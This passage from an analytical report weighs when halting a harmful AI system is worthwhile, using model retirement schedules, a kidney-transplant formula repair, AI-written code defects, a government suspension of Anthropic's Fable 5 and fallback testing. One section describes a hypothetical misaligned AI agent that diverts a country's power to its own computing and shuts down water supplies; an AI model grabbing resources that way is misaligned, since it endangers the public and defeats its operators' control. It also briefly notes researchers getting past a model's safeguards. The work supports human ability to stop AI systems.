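L is hard to estimate because a successful halt prevents anyone from observing it. A reasonable starting point is the planned end date, which for AI models appears in the developers' retirement schedules. The table draws on Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a similar list from OpenAI, and Google's *Gemini deprecations* and changelog. Where a schedule has no release date, the table uses the date in the model's full name, except for Claude Opus 3, where it uses the release month that Anthropic gives elsewhere. The last column assumes that harm flows at a constant rate from the model's release to its retirement.

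| Model | Start | End of service, past or scheduled | Months | Preventable share if D is 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 2 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 5, 2025 | June 1, 2026 | 16 | 25% |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 | 25% |
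| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | January 14, 2027 | 21 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | January 5, 2026 | 22 | 45% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | August 6, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 29 | 59% |

On these figures, a halt that takes a year would be useless against some models and would prevent more than half the harm from others. But the retirement dates are a poor substitute for L, partly because companies change them. In December 2025, Google listed Gemini 2.5 Pro for retirement in June 2026 at the earliest, a year after its release. By June, it had changed the earliest date to October 16. In September, it told existing users that it would keep serving the 2.5 models until further notice. On November 2, Google said it would start redirecting requests to a newer model on December 1, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reposts Google's announcements.

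With a D of 12 months, the preventable share is zero for the first of those dates, 25% for the second and 31% for the last. An analyst who treated the "earliest" date as the real one would have concluded that a halt at 12 months was pointless. In another case, Google moved the retirement of an image model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from October 2, 2026 to March 15, 2027, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

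A table of retired models also leaves out models still in service, so averaging the lifetimes in it underestimates L. For example, Anthropic had promised not to retire Claude Haiku 4.5 before October 15, 2026, and in early December the model was still active with no retirement date.

The harm still to come also depends on which uses of a model the halt ends. GPT-4o left the ChatGPT app on February 13, 2026, as Tech Digest's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o and other older ChatGPT models in February 2026* (2026) reported. It stayed available to software developers through OpenAI's programming interface, where its shutdown date is eleven months later. Harm to ChatGPT users therefore ended earlier than harm through other companies' products. The flow of harm in the app had probably shrunk long before the model was removed, since OpenAI said 0.1% of daily users still relied on GPT-4o.

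Other arrangements can extend a model's lifetime past the published date. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that sells access to Claude models, follows its own schedule rather than Anthropic's. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and Anthropic arranged continued access to Claude Opus 3 despite retiring it. Anthropic says it would ideally keep every model available, but the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. That cost has little to do with whether a model has been causing harm, so D and L are more plausibly independent here than at the agency.

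The bigger problem is that the harmful operation can continue after the model is retired. When Google retired Gemini 3.7 Flash after eight weeks, it automatically sent customers' requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a customer's product could keep running without the customer making any decision. Requests to a retired Claude model fail instead, so the customer has to choose a replacement and might catch an old fault while testing it, if the tests check for that fault. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests on the old and new models and compare the outputs. An agency that judged the new model by how well it agreed with the old one would approve a successor that repeated the same wrong refusals.

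Sienicki and Sienicki note that systems sharing data, instructions or operating conditions may make correlated errors. At the agency, the old case files and written instructions would survive a change of model. The agency has to test whether the fault survives too. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI exercise, the successors to Mythos 5 still showed about three-eighths of its severely harmful behaviour.

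Suppose the supplier plans to replace the model inside the screening system at month 14, while the agency's contract runs to month 24. If the successor doesn't have the fault, L is 14 months and a halt at month 12 prevents only 200 wrong refusals. If the successor keeps 37.5% of the flow, the halt prevents 575. If it keeps 80%, the halt prevents 1,000 (200 from the old model and 800 from the new one).

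These larger numbers apply only if the halt also covers the successor. If the agency blocks only the old model at month 12 and the supplier sends the old model's requests to the 80% successor two months early, the flow falls from 100 to 80 for those two months and then continues as it would have without the halt, so the halt prevents 40 wrong refusals.

Rapid replacement also makes the fault harder to trace. Sienicki and Sienicki use the term "control lag" for when a system changes faster than people can assess the changes and respond. They add that a lag doesn't prove that safeguards have failed, since existing restrictions may already cover the new version. But the agency needs two months just to trace its fault, which is longer than Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted. Its staff could finish investigating one model after the supplier had moved them to the next, and would then have to check whether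 their findings still applied.

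## How much of the damage already done can be repaired

A halt that stops every new wrong refusal still leaves 1,200 people without their benefit at month 12. That count doesn't show how much of the damage is repairable.

The agency can undo some of the damage by reversing a refusal and paying the missing months, much as Australia's government refunded unlawful debts from its automated Robodebt scheme. For other damage it can only pay compensation. An applicant who lost a rented flat while waiting may get money for it, but can't get the flat back because somebody else now lives there. Some damage is permanent. If an applicant couldn't afford her medicine and lost part of her sight, no payment will restore it. One refusal can cause all three kinds of damage to the same person, so an analyst has to classify each harm separately instead of putting each person in one category.

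In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a related distinction between an initial harm and its later impact. In an attack on a power grid, the initial harm is the grid going offline, and the impact includes the deaths and economic losses that follow. Rapid repair plans and compensation schemes can reduce the impact even after the initial harm has happened. They add that compensation can exceed the loss, so that someone who loses a job to AI but receives more than the old wage is better off, at least financially.

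*Committed harm* is harm whose cause has already occurred but whose effect has not yet appeared. Suppose one in 20 wrongly refused applicants loses their home six months after the refusal, and the agency halts the system at month 12. By then, 30 of the 600 people wrongly refused in the first six months have lost their homes. Another 30 of the 600 refused since then will lose theirs over the next six months, although the system is off. The halt prevents a further 60 losses among the people the system would have wrongly refused in its second year, but a manager might conclude that it had failed because the agency's count of lost homes doubles after the halt.

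The agency can save those 30 homes by reversing the refusals in time, but not by shutting down or changing the system. It should start with the people refused in month 7, because their six months run out first.

### Repair at a constant rate

The rule used so far updates the stock once a month, which is too coarse when repair takes only a few weeks. The continuous version is:

dS/dt = f − δS

Here dS/dt is the speed at which the stock changes, and δ is the monthly repair rate. The half-life, which is the time people take to repair half of any batch of harm, is 0.693/δ. The average harm lasts 1/δ. If the stock starts at zero, its size at the halt is:

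S(D) = (f/δ) × (1 − e^(−δD))

With f at 100 and D at 12, a half-life of ten years gives a stock of 1,159, and a half-life of one month gives 144. Each refusal in the first stock also lasts far longer. The *burden* of harm reflects both differences because it is the amount of harm multiplied by the time it lasts. Here, that is the number of months without benefit, added up over everyone refused.

At month 12, the burden still to come is S(D)/δ from refusals the system has already made and f × (L − D)/δ from those it would go on to make. The halt removes only the second part. The repair rate cancels out of the share:

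share of the remaining burden avoided = f(L − D) / (f(L − D) + S(D))

| | Half-life of ten years | Half-life of one month |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a wrong refusal | 173 months | 1.4 months |
| Stock at the halt | 1,159 | 144 |
| Burden before the halt | 7,000 | 1,523 |
| Burden after the halt from earlier refusals | 200,700 | 208 |
| Burden the halt avoids | 207,700 | 1,731 |
| Share of the remaining burden avoided | 51% | 89% |

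Slow repair gives an agency more reason to halt and more work afterwards. Each refusal the halt prevents would have lasted 120 times as long as with fast repair, so the halt avoids 120 times as much burden. But nearly half of the remaining burden would still occur after a halt, compared with 11% when repair is fast. If the agency shortened the half-life from ten years to one once the system was off, the 200,700 months of burden still to come would fall to about 20,100.

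If nobody can repair the harm at all, 1/δ is infinite, so the burden has to be counted up to a cut-off date. With a cut-off ten years after the first refusal, the halt would avoid 122,400 of the 252,000 months of harm still to come at month 12, or 49%.

In the model, repair speeds up as the stock of damage grows, which isn't true of an appeals office that clears 40 cases a month however many are waiting. People in the model also eventually repair all the damage, which was far from true of one of the largest recent attempts to repair the effects of a faulty formula.

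### Kidney waiting times

A US patient's place in the queue for a donated kidney depends largely on waiting time. The clock starts when the patient begins dialysis, or when a listed patient's estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), an estimate of kidney function, falls to 20 or below. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* that an equation published in 1999 raised the result for every Black patient by 21%, and later versions raised it by 16% or 8%. A Black patient whose eGFR would have been 19 without the race term could therefore score 22, which was too high to start the clock before dialysis.

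The halt and the repair were separate decisions in this case, which makes it useful even though the cause was a formula rather than an AI system. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US transplant rules, banned race-based formulas for its purposes on July 27, 2022. The ban changed what happened to new patients. Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, reports that the share of new Black candidates who joined the list before starting dialysis rose from 25.4% to 28.6%. Some of the other improvements Li reports may come from the repair, because the two policies overlapped.

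Patients already on the list kept their late starting dates until a second policy took effect on January 5, 2023. Under that policy, described in *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate* (Poff, 2022), hospitals had a year to search their lists for Black candidates and send in old blood tests showing that a patient would have qualified earlier without the race term. The OPTN then gave the patient an earlier starting date, which could be before the patient had joined the list. The committees behind the policy first proposed making it voluntary, but public comments persuaded them to require it.

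Howell (2024) reports in *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* that 13,528 patients regained waiting time in the first year. The median gain was 1.7 years and the largest was 21. Repair began slowly, with only 598 of the year's 14,701 corrections made in the first three months, compared with 2,320 in June alone. If δ were constant and there were no new harm, repair would have been fastest at the start, when the stock was largest.

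By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had gotten back 51,061 years of waiting time, or about 2.4 years each, according to HealthDay (2026). Transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then declined slowly, at the same pace as among other candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) that 7,484 of the patients who got time back had received a kidney.

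Moving one patient up a queue moves others down, so a repair like this could have shifted the harm to other patients. The researchers found no significant change in transplant rates for other candidates. But the overall transplant rate was rising during the study, which may have reduced the effect on them.

Fewer than one in three Black candidates had waiting time restored. Obayemi and colleagues followed the process at Northwestern Medicine, a large centre in Chicago, where 274 patients had been identified through the national list as possibly eligible for a correction.

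| Outcome at Northwestern Medicine | Patients |
|---|---|
| Got waiting time back | 109 |
| No qualifying blood test in the centre's records | 104 |
| No longer on the waiting list | 26 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

The centre helped 109 of 274 patients, or 40%, but this may understate the share of the harm it repaired, because the formula may never have delayed some of the 104 patients without a qualifying test. If it delayed none of those 104, the centre helped 109 of the other 170, or 64%. The OPTN can't work out the national share either, because it didn't collect lists of who had qualified and who hadn't. To avoid another round of public comment, it asked hospitals only to confirm that they had done the search.

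Many old test results were in the files of emergency departments, family doctors and commercial laboratories. Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher quoted by Glasgow (2026) in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*, thinks patients with better access to care probably had better access to old results too. Some patients learn they have kidney disease only when their kidneys fail, so they may have no earlier test to find. A repair that depends on old records can therefore miss the patients the health system had served worst.

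The policy also never covered people who hadn't reached the waiting list. The patients it did help regained their place in the queue, but not the time they had spent on dialysis. Obayemi and colleagues cite an estimate that only 40.7% of patients survive five years on haemodialysis, the common form of dialysis, so some patients will have died before the policy could help them.

Repair continued long after the halt. In 2025, hospitals still had to check every newly registered candidate. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) describes a proposal to make them document which records they search and tell patients the result.

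### Faulty code that outlives the tool

Withdrawing an AI coding tool stops it from writing more code, but the code it has already written stays in use until someone changes it. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined 302,600 changes that five AI coding assistants had made to public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each change and found 484,366 new problems. Of the 464,900 they could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project.

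| Time since the problem appeared | Problems tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

A constant repair rate doesn't fit these figures. Even if every problem in the youngest group were a full three months old, a rate that left 21.3% after three months would leave only about 1% after nine (0.213 cubed), but 22.8% remain in the oldest group. Developers seem to remove most problems early and then leave the rest. For example, one developer removed an unused variable the next day, while a web request with no time limit that an AI agent added in December 2024 was still there when Liu and colleagues checked.

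The evidence for this pattern is imperfect. The age groups contain different problems, so the table doesn't follow one batch over time. Liu and colleagues also scanned code branches that developers may never have merged into the main project, and a problem there could count as gone without anyone fixing it. Most of the problems (89%) were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but rarely cause failures. Only 4.7% were security problems, so we can't infer much about them from the overall survival rate.

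Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tracked lines of code, faulty or not, in 215 projects. By the end of 2025, developers had changed or deleted 28.0% of the lines from AI agents and 34.5% of the lines from humans, giving each contribution equal weight. So even if the projects had banned the agents, most of the agents' code would still have been running at least five months after it was added. Rahman and colleagues point out that code can survive because it works or because nobody has found its defects yet. A security hole that no attacker has used yet is a possible source of committed harm, because withdrawing the agent doesn't close it.

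A halt can slow the repair, because the same tools also fix problems. In Liu and colleagues' data, the assistants removed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, so without them the projects might have had slightly more. But the assistants introduced about 1.5 security problems for each one they fixed. The balance was worse in vibe coding, where developers leave all the writing to an AI agent. *SWE-chat* (2026) reports that vibe coding introduced 0.47 security problems per 1,000 lines and fixed 0.08, compared with 0.12 and 0.04 when humans wrote the code alone.

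The repair rate can also fall over time. GitHub reviews published security warnings before adding them to its main database, and *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) reports that the median wait for review rose from 0.4 days for warnings published in January 2026 to 41.4 days for those published in September. This is a delay in reviewing warnings, not in fixing code, but developers who rely on reviewed warnings will learn about security holes later. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) describes the long-term effects on maintenance as insufficiently understood.

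The kidney case and the code data both fit a stock with two parts better than a single half-life. Suppose the agency can reverse 40% of its wrong refusals, with a half-life of six months, but will never find the records it needs to reverse the other 60%. At month 12 the stock is 980, of which 260 are repairable and 720 are not. After the halt, the stock falls towards 720. Without the halt, the permanent part would reach 1,440 by month 24. Anyone who estimated δ from the first few months of successful appeals would wrongly expect the whole stock to clear.

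### Reversibility in official tests of severity

Article 7(2) of the European Union's AI Act lists what the European Commission must consider before it adds a use of AI to the Act's high-risk list. One criterion is how easily people can correct or reverse the system's outcome with the technical means available. Under the Act, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights doesn't count as easily reversible. If a wrong refusal of benefits harms a fundamental right, a quick appeals process wouldn't change that. Another criterion is whether existing EU law offers effective redress, not counting claims for damages.

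The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) define the severity of an impact by its scale, scope and "irremediable character". The UN human rights office's guide to the principles explains the last term as any limit on restoring people to a position at least equivalent to their earlier one. Compensation counts only to the extent that it can restore them to that position. The guide also includes people whom the impact will affect later, so it covers committed harm. Under the principles, a company that can't deal with every impact at once should begin with the most severe ones and those that delay would make irremediable. The agency would therefore begin with the applicants closest to losing their homes.

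Neither test requires a repair rate. That is reasonable for the Commission, which has to classify whole categories of use, often with little evidence on how fast people could repair the damage. But a decision to halt a particular system should take the rate into account, because two agencies that can both reverse every refusal may take very different lengths of time.

### Prevention or correction

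Audits, fines and model updates usually follow a harmful incident. If the harm is irreversible, they come too late for the first victims, but they can still protect other people. If one wrong refusal in 100 leads to a permanent injury, the halt at month 12 still spares 12 people. Some people want regulators to concentrate on prevention before deployment whenever harm is irreversible, but regulators have to rely almost entirely on it only when most of the permanent harm occurs before anyone could stop the system, as in a single catastrophe.

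Permanence is also a poor guide to severity. An unused variable may stay in a program forever and do almost no harm, while a family that loses its benefit for six months may suffer badly even if the agency later pays it back in full. A rule requiring strict prevention of all irreversible harm would therefore direct effort to problems as minor as the unused variable.

Bernardi and colleagues argue that restricting what AI systems can do also blocks beneficial uses, and becomes less feasible as cheaper training lets more developers build capable systems. They want society to complement restrictions by preparing for harmful uses, including by planning remedies.

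Whether a harm is reversible can also depend on choices made before it happens. At Northwestern Medicine, a patient could be unable to regain a lost place in the queue because a blood test was missing, while another patient got back years of waiting time. An agency that pays before deployment to store the data behind each refusal will be able to repair some harm that would otherwise be permanent.

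## What stopping costs the people who depend on the system

Halting the screening system also harms the people it helps, and we have not counted that harm so far. Suppose that each month the system gets money to 2,400 applicants with valid claims about a week sooner than caseworkers would. A halt would delay those payments, so preventable harm alone overstates the value of stopping.

Let b be the benefit that users lose for each month the system is off. Let K(D) be the *transition cost*, the one-off cost of changing to another way of working, including rehiring and retraining caseworkers. K depends on D because people usually build more of their work around a system the longer they use it. Then:

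remaining value of a stop = (f − b)(L − D) − K(D)

Every term has to be in the same unit. Getting 2,400 people their money a quarter of a month sooner saves 600 months of waiting. To express that in wrong refusals, the agency has to decide how many months of waiting are as bad as one wrong refusal. If it chooses ten, b is 60. Suppose also that caseworkers keep leaving, so that each month of use adds 200 months of waiting to an eventual changeover. K is then 20D. With f at 100 and L at 24, the remaining value is:

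(100 − 60)(24 − D) − 20D = 960 − 60D

The last column of the table assumes that the agency has another way of doing the system's work while the system is halted, and that this fallback cuts b from 60 to 30.

| Halt at month | Harm prevented | Benefits lost | Transition cost | Remaining value | Remaining value with a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,800 | 1,080 | 120 | 600 | 1,140 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 720 | 240 | 240 | 600 |
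| 16 | 800 | 480 | 320 | 0 | 240 |
| 18 | 600 | 360 | 360 | −120 | 60 |
| 20 | 400 | 240 | 400 | −240 | −120 |

The net benefit of a halt at month 12 is only a fifth of the harm it prevents. At month 16 the net benefit is zero, although a halt could still prevent 800 wrong refusals. Each month of delay reduces the net benefit by 60 units, of which 40 are net harm and 20 are extra transition cost.

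With the fallback, the formula becomes 1,680 − 90D and the limit moves to about month 18.7. For a halt at month 12, the fallback adds 360 units of value. If the agency sees a one in four chance of needing such a halt, preparing the fallback is worth up to 90 units. A good fallback would probably make the changeover easier too. If it halved K, the limit would move to month 21.

These results depend heavily on the exchange rate between waiting and refusals. If one wrong refusal is as bad as 20 months of waiting, b is 30, K is 10D and the halt is worthwhile until month 21, even without a fallback. If it is only as bad as five months of waiting, b is 120 and a full halt is never worthwhile. The right rate can't be calculated, so the agency should publish the one it uses and show the results under others.

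The limit also moves if the halt is incomplete. We saw earlier that copied lists and a replacement tool reduced the harm prevented by a full shutdown to 68 refusals a month. Replacing 100 with 68 and changing nothing else moves the limit from month 16 to about month 7. That is too pessimistic, because districts that buy a replacement also get faster approvals from it, which lowers b. A partial halt that sends only the refusals to caseworkers would lose hardly any of the benefit.

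The formula also assumes that the system's planned end at month 24 costs nothing. If the agency would have to make the same changeover then, at a cost of 20 × 24 = 480 units, halting earlier avoids that later cost. The remaining value becomes 1,440 − 60D, which stays positive until month 24. A planned ending should cost less than a sudden one, because staff have time to prepare. If the planned ending cost 200 units, the limit would be about month 19.3. An analyst who includes the cost of stopping early should therefore also estimate the cost of the planned ending.

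### Who gains and who loses

Although the total is zero at month 16, halting the system makes a great difference to the 800 people it would otherwise go on to refuse. If it keeps running, 19,200 other applicants get their money a week sooner over the next eight months and the agency's applicants avoid 3,200 months of waiting during a changeover, but neither benefit helps the 800.

Under the Kaldor–Hicks test in economics, a change passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do so. A total like 960 − 60D is a test of this kind. If the agency does not intend to find and pay the people it wrongly refuses, it has a reason to halt the system even after month 16.

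A halt can also be unfair to the applicants who wait longer because of it. They are poor too, and the average of one week may hide a few people who wait for months and lose their homes. The agency should list each group's gains and losses next to the total and check whether any group suffers severe harm. The supplier's fee mostly cancels out in the total, since the agency saves what the supplier loses.

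The sizes of b and K depend on how people rely on the system. An organisation may be unable to do its work without the system, or its staff may have lost the skill to do the work themselves. Users may be emotionally attached to the system. Or the system may control something that a whole population needs, such as water or electricity.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US order of June 12, 2026 cut off customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with almost no warning. The two were the same underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier with strong safeguards, and had given Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small group of cybersecurity defenders. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to an Anthropic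 source, the government then called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes.

The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours later.

Restoring access took much longer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products worldwide on July 1, as also reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Customers who reached the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

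The best-documented effects are technical. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, an Estonian report based on Bleeping Computer's coverage, says sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error. New sessions went to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order didn't cover. Requests to Fable 5 from other companies' software failed, and Anthropic advised those companies to switch models. The UK's minister for AI said the pause had affected customers in Britain and the United States.

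Some customers reportedly had a fallback that worked. Cosmic, whose customers run AI agents on its platform, claims in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it automatically moved every agent from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 with no downtime. Cosmic has an obvious interest in saying so, and uptime doesn't measure whether the agents did their work as well on the older model.

The defenders who used Mythos 5 probably lost more. Cyber Security News reports that the programme included about 200 vetted organisations and that the suspension left defenders of critical infrastructure without its most advanced tools for finding weaknesses. Here b is itself a safety benefit, because a halt meant to prevent cyberattacks may have left some software flaws undiscovered for longer, and attackers could have used them.

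None of these accounts measures the work or security that customers lost, so they can't supply a value for b. But they suggest the transition cost was lower than it would be for most systems. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, and many could return to the model they had used the week before. If the same order had come after a year, it would have disrupted products built and tested around Fable 5. The lack of notice raised the transition cost, because nobody could finish a task or choose a replacement beforehand.

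Some of the disruption continued after the halt ended. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. It stops the technique that had worried the government in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Cosmic's customers had to switch their agents back to Fable 5 by hand, so anyone who didn't notice it was available again stayed on the older model. For a temporary halt, K should include the disruption from bringing the system back.

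The value of f is just as uncertain. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic claimed that other models were comparably capable. It later supported this by reporting that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the one piece of attack code involved. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented little harm from that technique, but the government never published its specific concern.

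### Doctors who find fewer growths without AI

People who rely on an AI system can also lose the skill they would need if it were stopped. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen.

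*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

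| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after the tool arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after the tool arrived | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so doctors found an adenoma in about 60 fewer of every 1,000 examinations.

Taken at face value, the figures imply that switching the tool off now would lower a clinic's detection rate from 25.3% to 22.4%, a loss of 2.9 percentage points. Yet before the tool arrived, the same doctors had found more without it than they later found with it. For a decision to halt, b has to reflect how well people would do the work now, even if the system has made them worse at it. If their skill returns with practice, the loss shrinks over time and the temporary part of it belongs in K.

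Lost skill may not explain the whole drop, however. The study was observational and compared different patients before and after. Detection was lower afterwards even with AI, which suggests that something else may also have changed, such as the mix of patients or the number of examinations each doctor had to do. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients and still found a drop, but they couldn't adjust for everything.

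Three months is also a short time, and none of the doctors in the study stopped using AI for good. They moved between examinations with and without it, so the results don't show how quickly they would recover after a full halt. The study is a good reason to test people's unaided skill regularly, but it isn't strong enough to estimate how fast K grows.

### GPT-4o and emotional attachment

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, as a product change and not to prevent harm. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around the old model and others because they missed its warmth or thought of it as a companion. Within about a day, chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired it from the app in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

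Users had GPT-5 as a fallback from the start. That helped people who needed a task done, but was much less help to those who wanted the particular model they had lost. For these users, a better replacement may hardly reduce b. Longer notice might reduce it more, because it gives people time to say goodbye, save their conversations or find support.

The episode also shows that users' dependence on a system can lead a company to reverse a halt. If OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o because it was harming people, the protests could have restarted the flow of harm within days. Estimates of a halt's value should account for the chance of reversal.

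After August only paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o, so most users couldn't have relied on it by the time it was retired. The share of daily users who still did, 0.1%, is therefore weak evidence that attachment had almost disappeared. Those who remained may also have been the most attached, and with a user base as large as ChatGPT's, they still numbered many thousands.

Emotional dependence makes it hard to separate f from b. Perez mentions a series of wrongful-death suits over ChatGPT, several of which concern GPT-4o. The families allege that the chatbot deepened a user's isolation or encouraged suicide. If they are right, the warm manner that some users valued was dangerous for others, and a person could feel helped by it while it was harming them. Grief at losing the model is still a real harm of stopping. But an analyst who counts it should also count the growth of unhealthy attachment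 as part of the flow of harm, because with every month of operation, more people would be hurt by losing the model.

### Critical infrastructure

When a system controls physical equipment, how it stops can matter as much as when. Perez gives the example of an escalator. Its emergency button stops it immediately, which can injure riders, so for ordinary halts engineers use a "glide stop" that slows it gradually. A chemical plant is much harder to stop. Cutting the power abruptly can cause a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas, so trained operators have to shut the plant down in a set order.

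An orderly shutdown lowers the transition cost, K, but makes D longer. If the agency in the running example spent month 13 winding the system down instead of switching it off at month 12, the halt would prevent 40 units of net harm in each of the remaining 11 months, or 440 in total. Switching it off at month 12 prevents 480 units but has a transition cost of 240, which leaves a net benefit of 240. The slower halt is therefore better only if its transition cost is below 200 units.

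Perez also describes a hypothetical AI agent that controls a country's energy allocation. The agent is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its operators don't share. It diverts power to its own computing, and the desalination plants that supply most of the country's drinking water shut down. Once the agent is halted, the plants take several days to regain capacity, and in the meantime the population has no other source of water.

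The plants were already down before the halt, so not all those days without water count as a cost of the halt. Most of the damage after the halt is residual harm from what the agent did before. Dependence on the agent matters only if the operators need it to restart the plants. If they could restart the plants in four days with a working allocation system and seven days by hand, only the three extra days would belong in K, and only if the agent could be trusted to help.

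No AI agent has caused such a shortage, but Perez points out that the loss of water is realistic, since a bacterial bloom shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in early September 2026. Stored water would have helped in either case. For critical infrastructure, the most useful fallback may be a reserve of whatever people need from the system, because it works whatever the cause of the failure.

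### Recording the costs and testing a fallback

An agency that waits until an emergency to estimate b and K will have to rely on whoever is available, often the supplier. It would do better to write the estimates down while the system is working and update them as the system spreads.

A good starting point is to list the processes that use the system. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* collects advice on this from security companies, prompted by bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act, which would ensure that developers can suspend dangerous systems. The companies recommend recording where AI models sit in critical processes, which providers each process relies on, and what data and other systems are connected. They sell security products, but their advice is sensible and takes little work to follow.

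For each process, the agency can then record who would be affected, how long they could wait before suffering serious harm, and who would take over the work. It should also note the evidence for each estimate, because an estimate that applicants would wait a week longer is more reliable if it comes from last month's payment records than from the supplier's brochure. Each entry needs a date because K grows over time.

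O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree fallbacks with their customers in advance and write possible restrictions into contracts, so that a halt doesn't come as a surprise. In one of their invented scenarios, a developer caps everyone's use of a model except for safety-critical customers it has approved beforehand, such as emergency services, and contacts other safety-critical customers to discuss a fallback. An exemption like this keeps the benefits where losing them would be most dangerous, but the model can still cause harm through exempt accounts, for example if attackers break into them, as they do with trusted accounts in another scenario.

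An untested fallback may not work, so the agency has to try it. It could switch the system off in one district for two weeks and compare payment times, error rates and staff hours with those in the other four. Staff should use only what they would have in a real halt, without help from the supplier. The agency should also practise switching back, because it will have to add the claims staff handled by hand to the system's records.

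A short test can make a weak fallback look adequate. Suppose caseworkers across the agency can process 2,000 of the 2,400 valid claims that arrive each month. After two weeks the backlog is only about 200, which staff could clear with some overtime. After 12 months it is 4,800, and applicants have spent a total of 28,800 months waiting. If ten months of waiting count as one refusal, that is 2,880 units of harm, more than twice what the halt prevents. The test therefore has to measure how many claims staff can process in a month, not just whether they kept up. If they can't keep up, the queue grows every month, so b isn't constant, and the agency has to add staff or use a narrower halt.

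The fallback also mustn't share the system's weaknesses. During the June withdrawal, Opus 4.8 was a useful replacement for Fable 5 because the order covered only two models. An order against all of Anthropic's models would have removed Opus 4.8 too. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, told companies to choose a replacement based on each task's risk instead of accepting Anthropic's automatic one. If the agency's fallback is another model, the test has to include cases the first system is known to get wrong.

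Few organisations seem prepared for a shutdown. ITPro cites a survey by Kiteworks, a security software company, in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisation had no tested way to shut down a running AI agent in real time. An organisation that has never tested a shutdown probably doesn't know how well it would manage without the system.

### Does counting dependence reward developers for creating it?

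If a halt is worth less when people depend on a system, a developer can protect its product by making people depend on it. In the running example, raising the growth of K from 20 to 40 units a month moves the limit from month 16 to month 12. The supplier could do this by storing case files in a format that no other software reads, or by encouraging the agency to lay off its caseworkers sooner. Perez notes that the party that profits from a system may have no incentive to interrupt it.

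Developers already use the size of their user base as an argument. Three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic objected to a narrow flaw being treated as grounds for recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its main complaint was that the flaw was minor, which is a fair point if true. But a developer whose model had a serious flaw could cite its number of users too.

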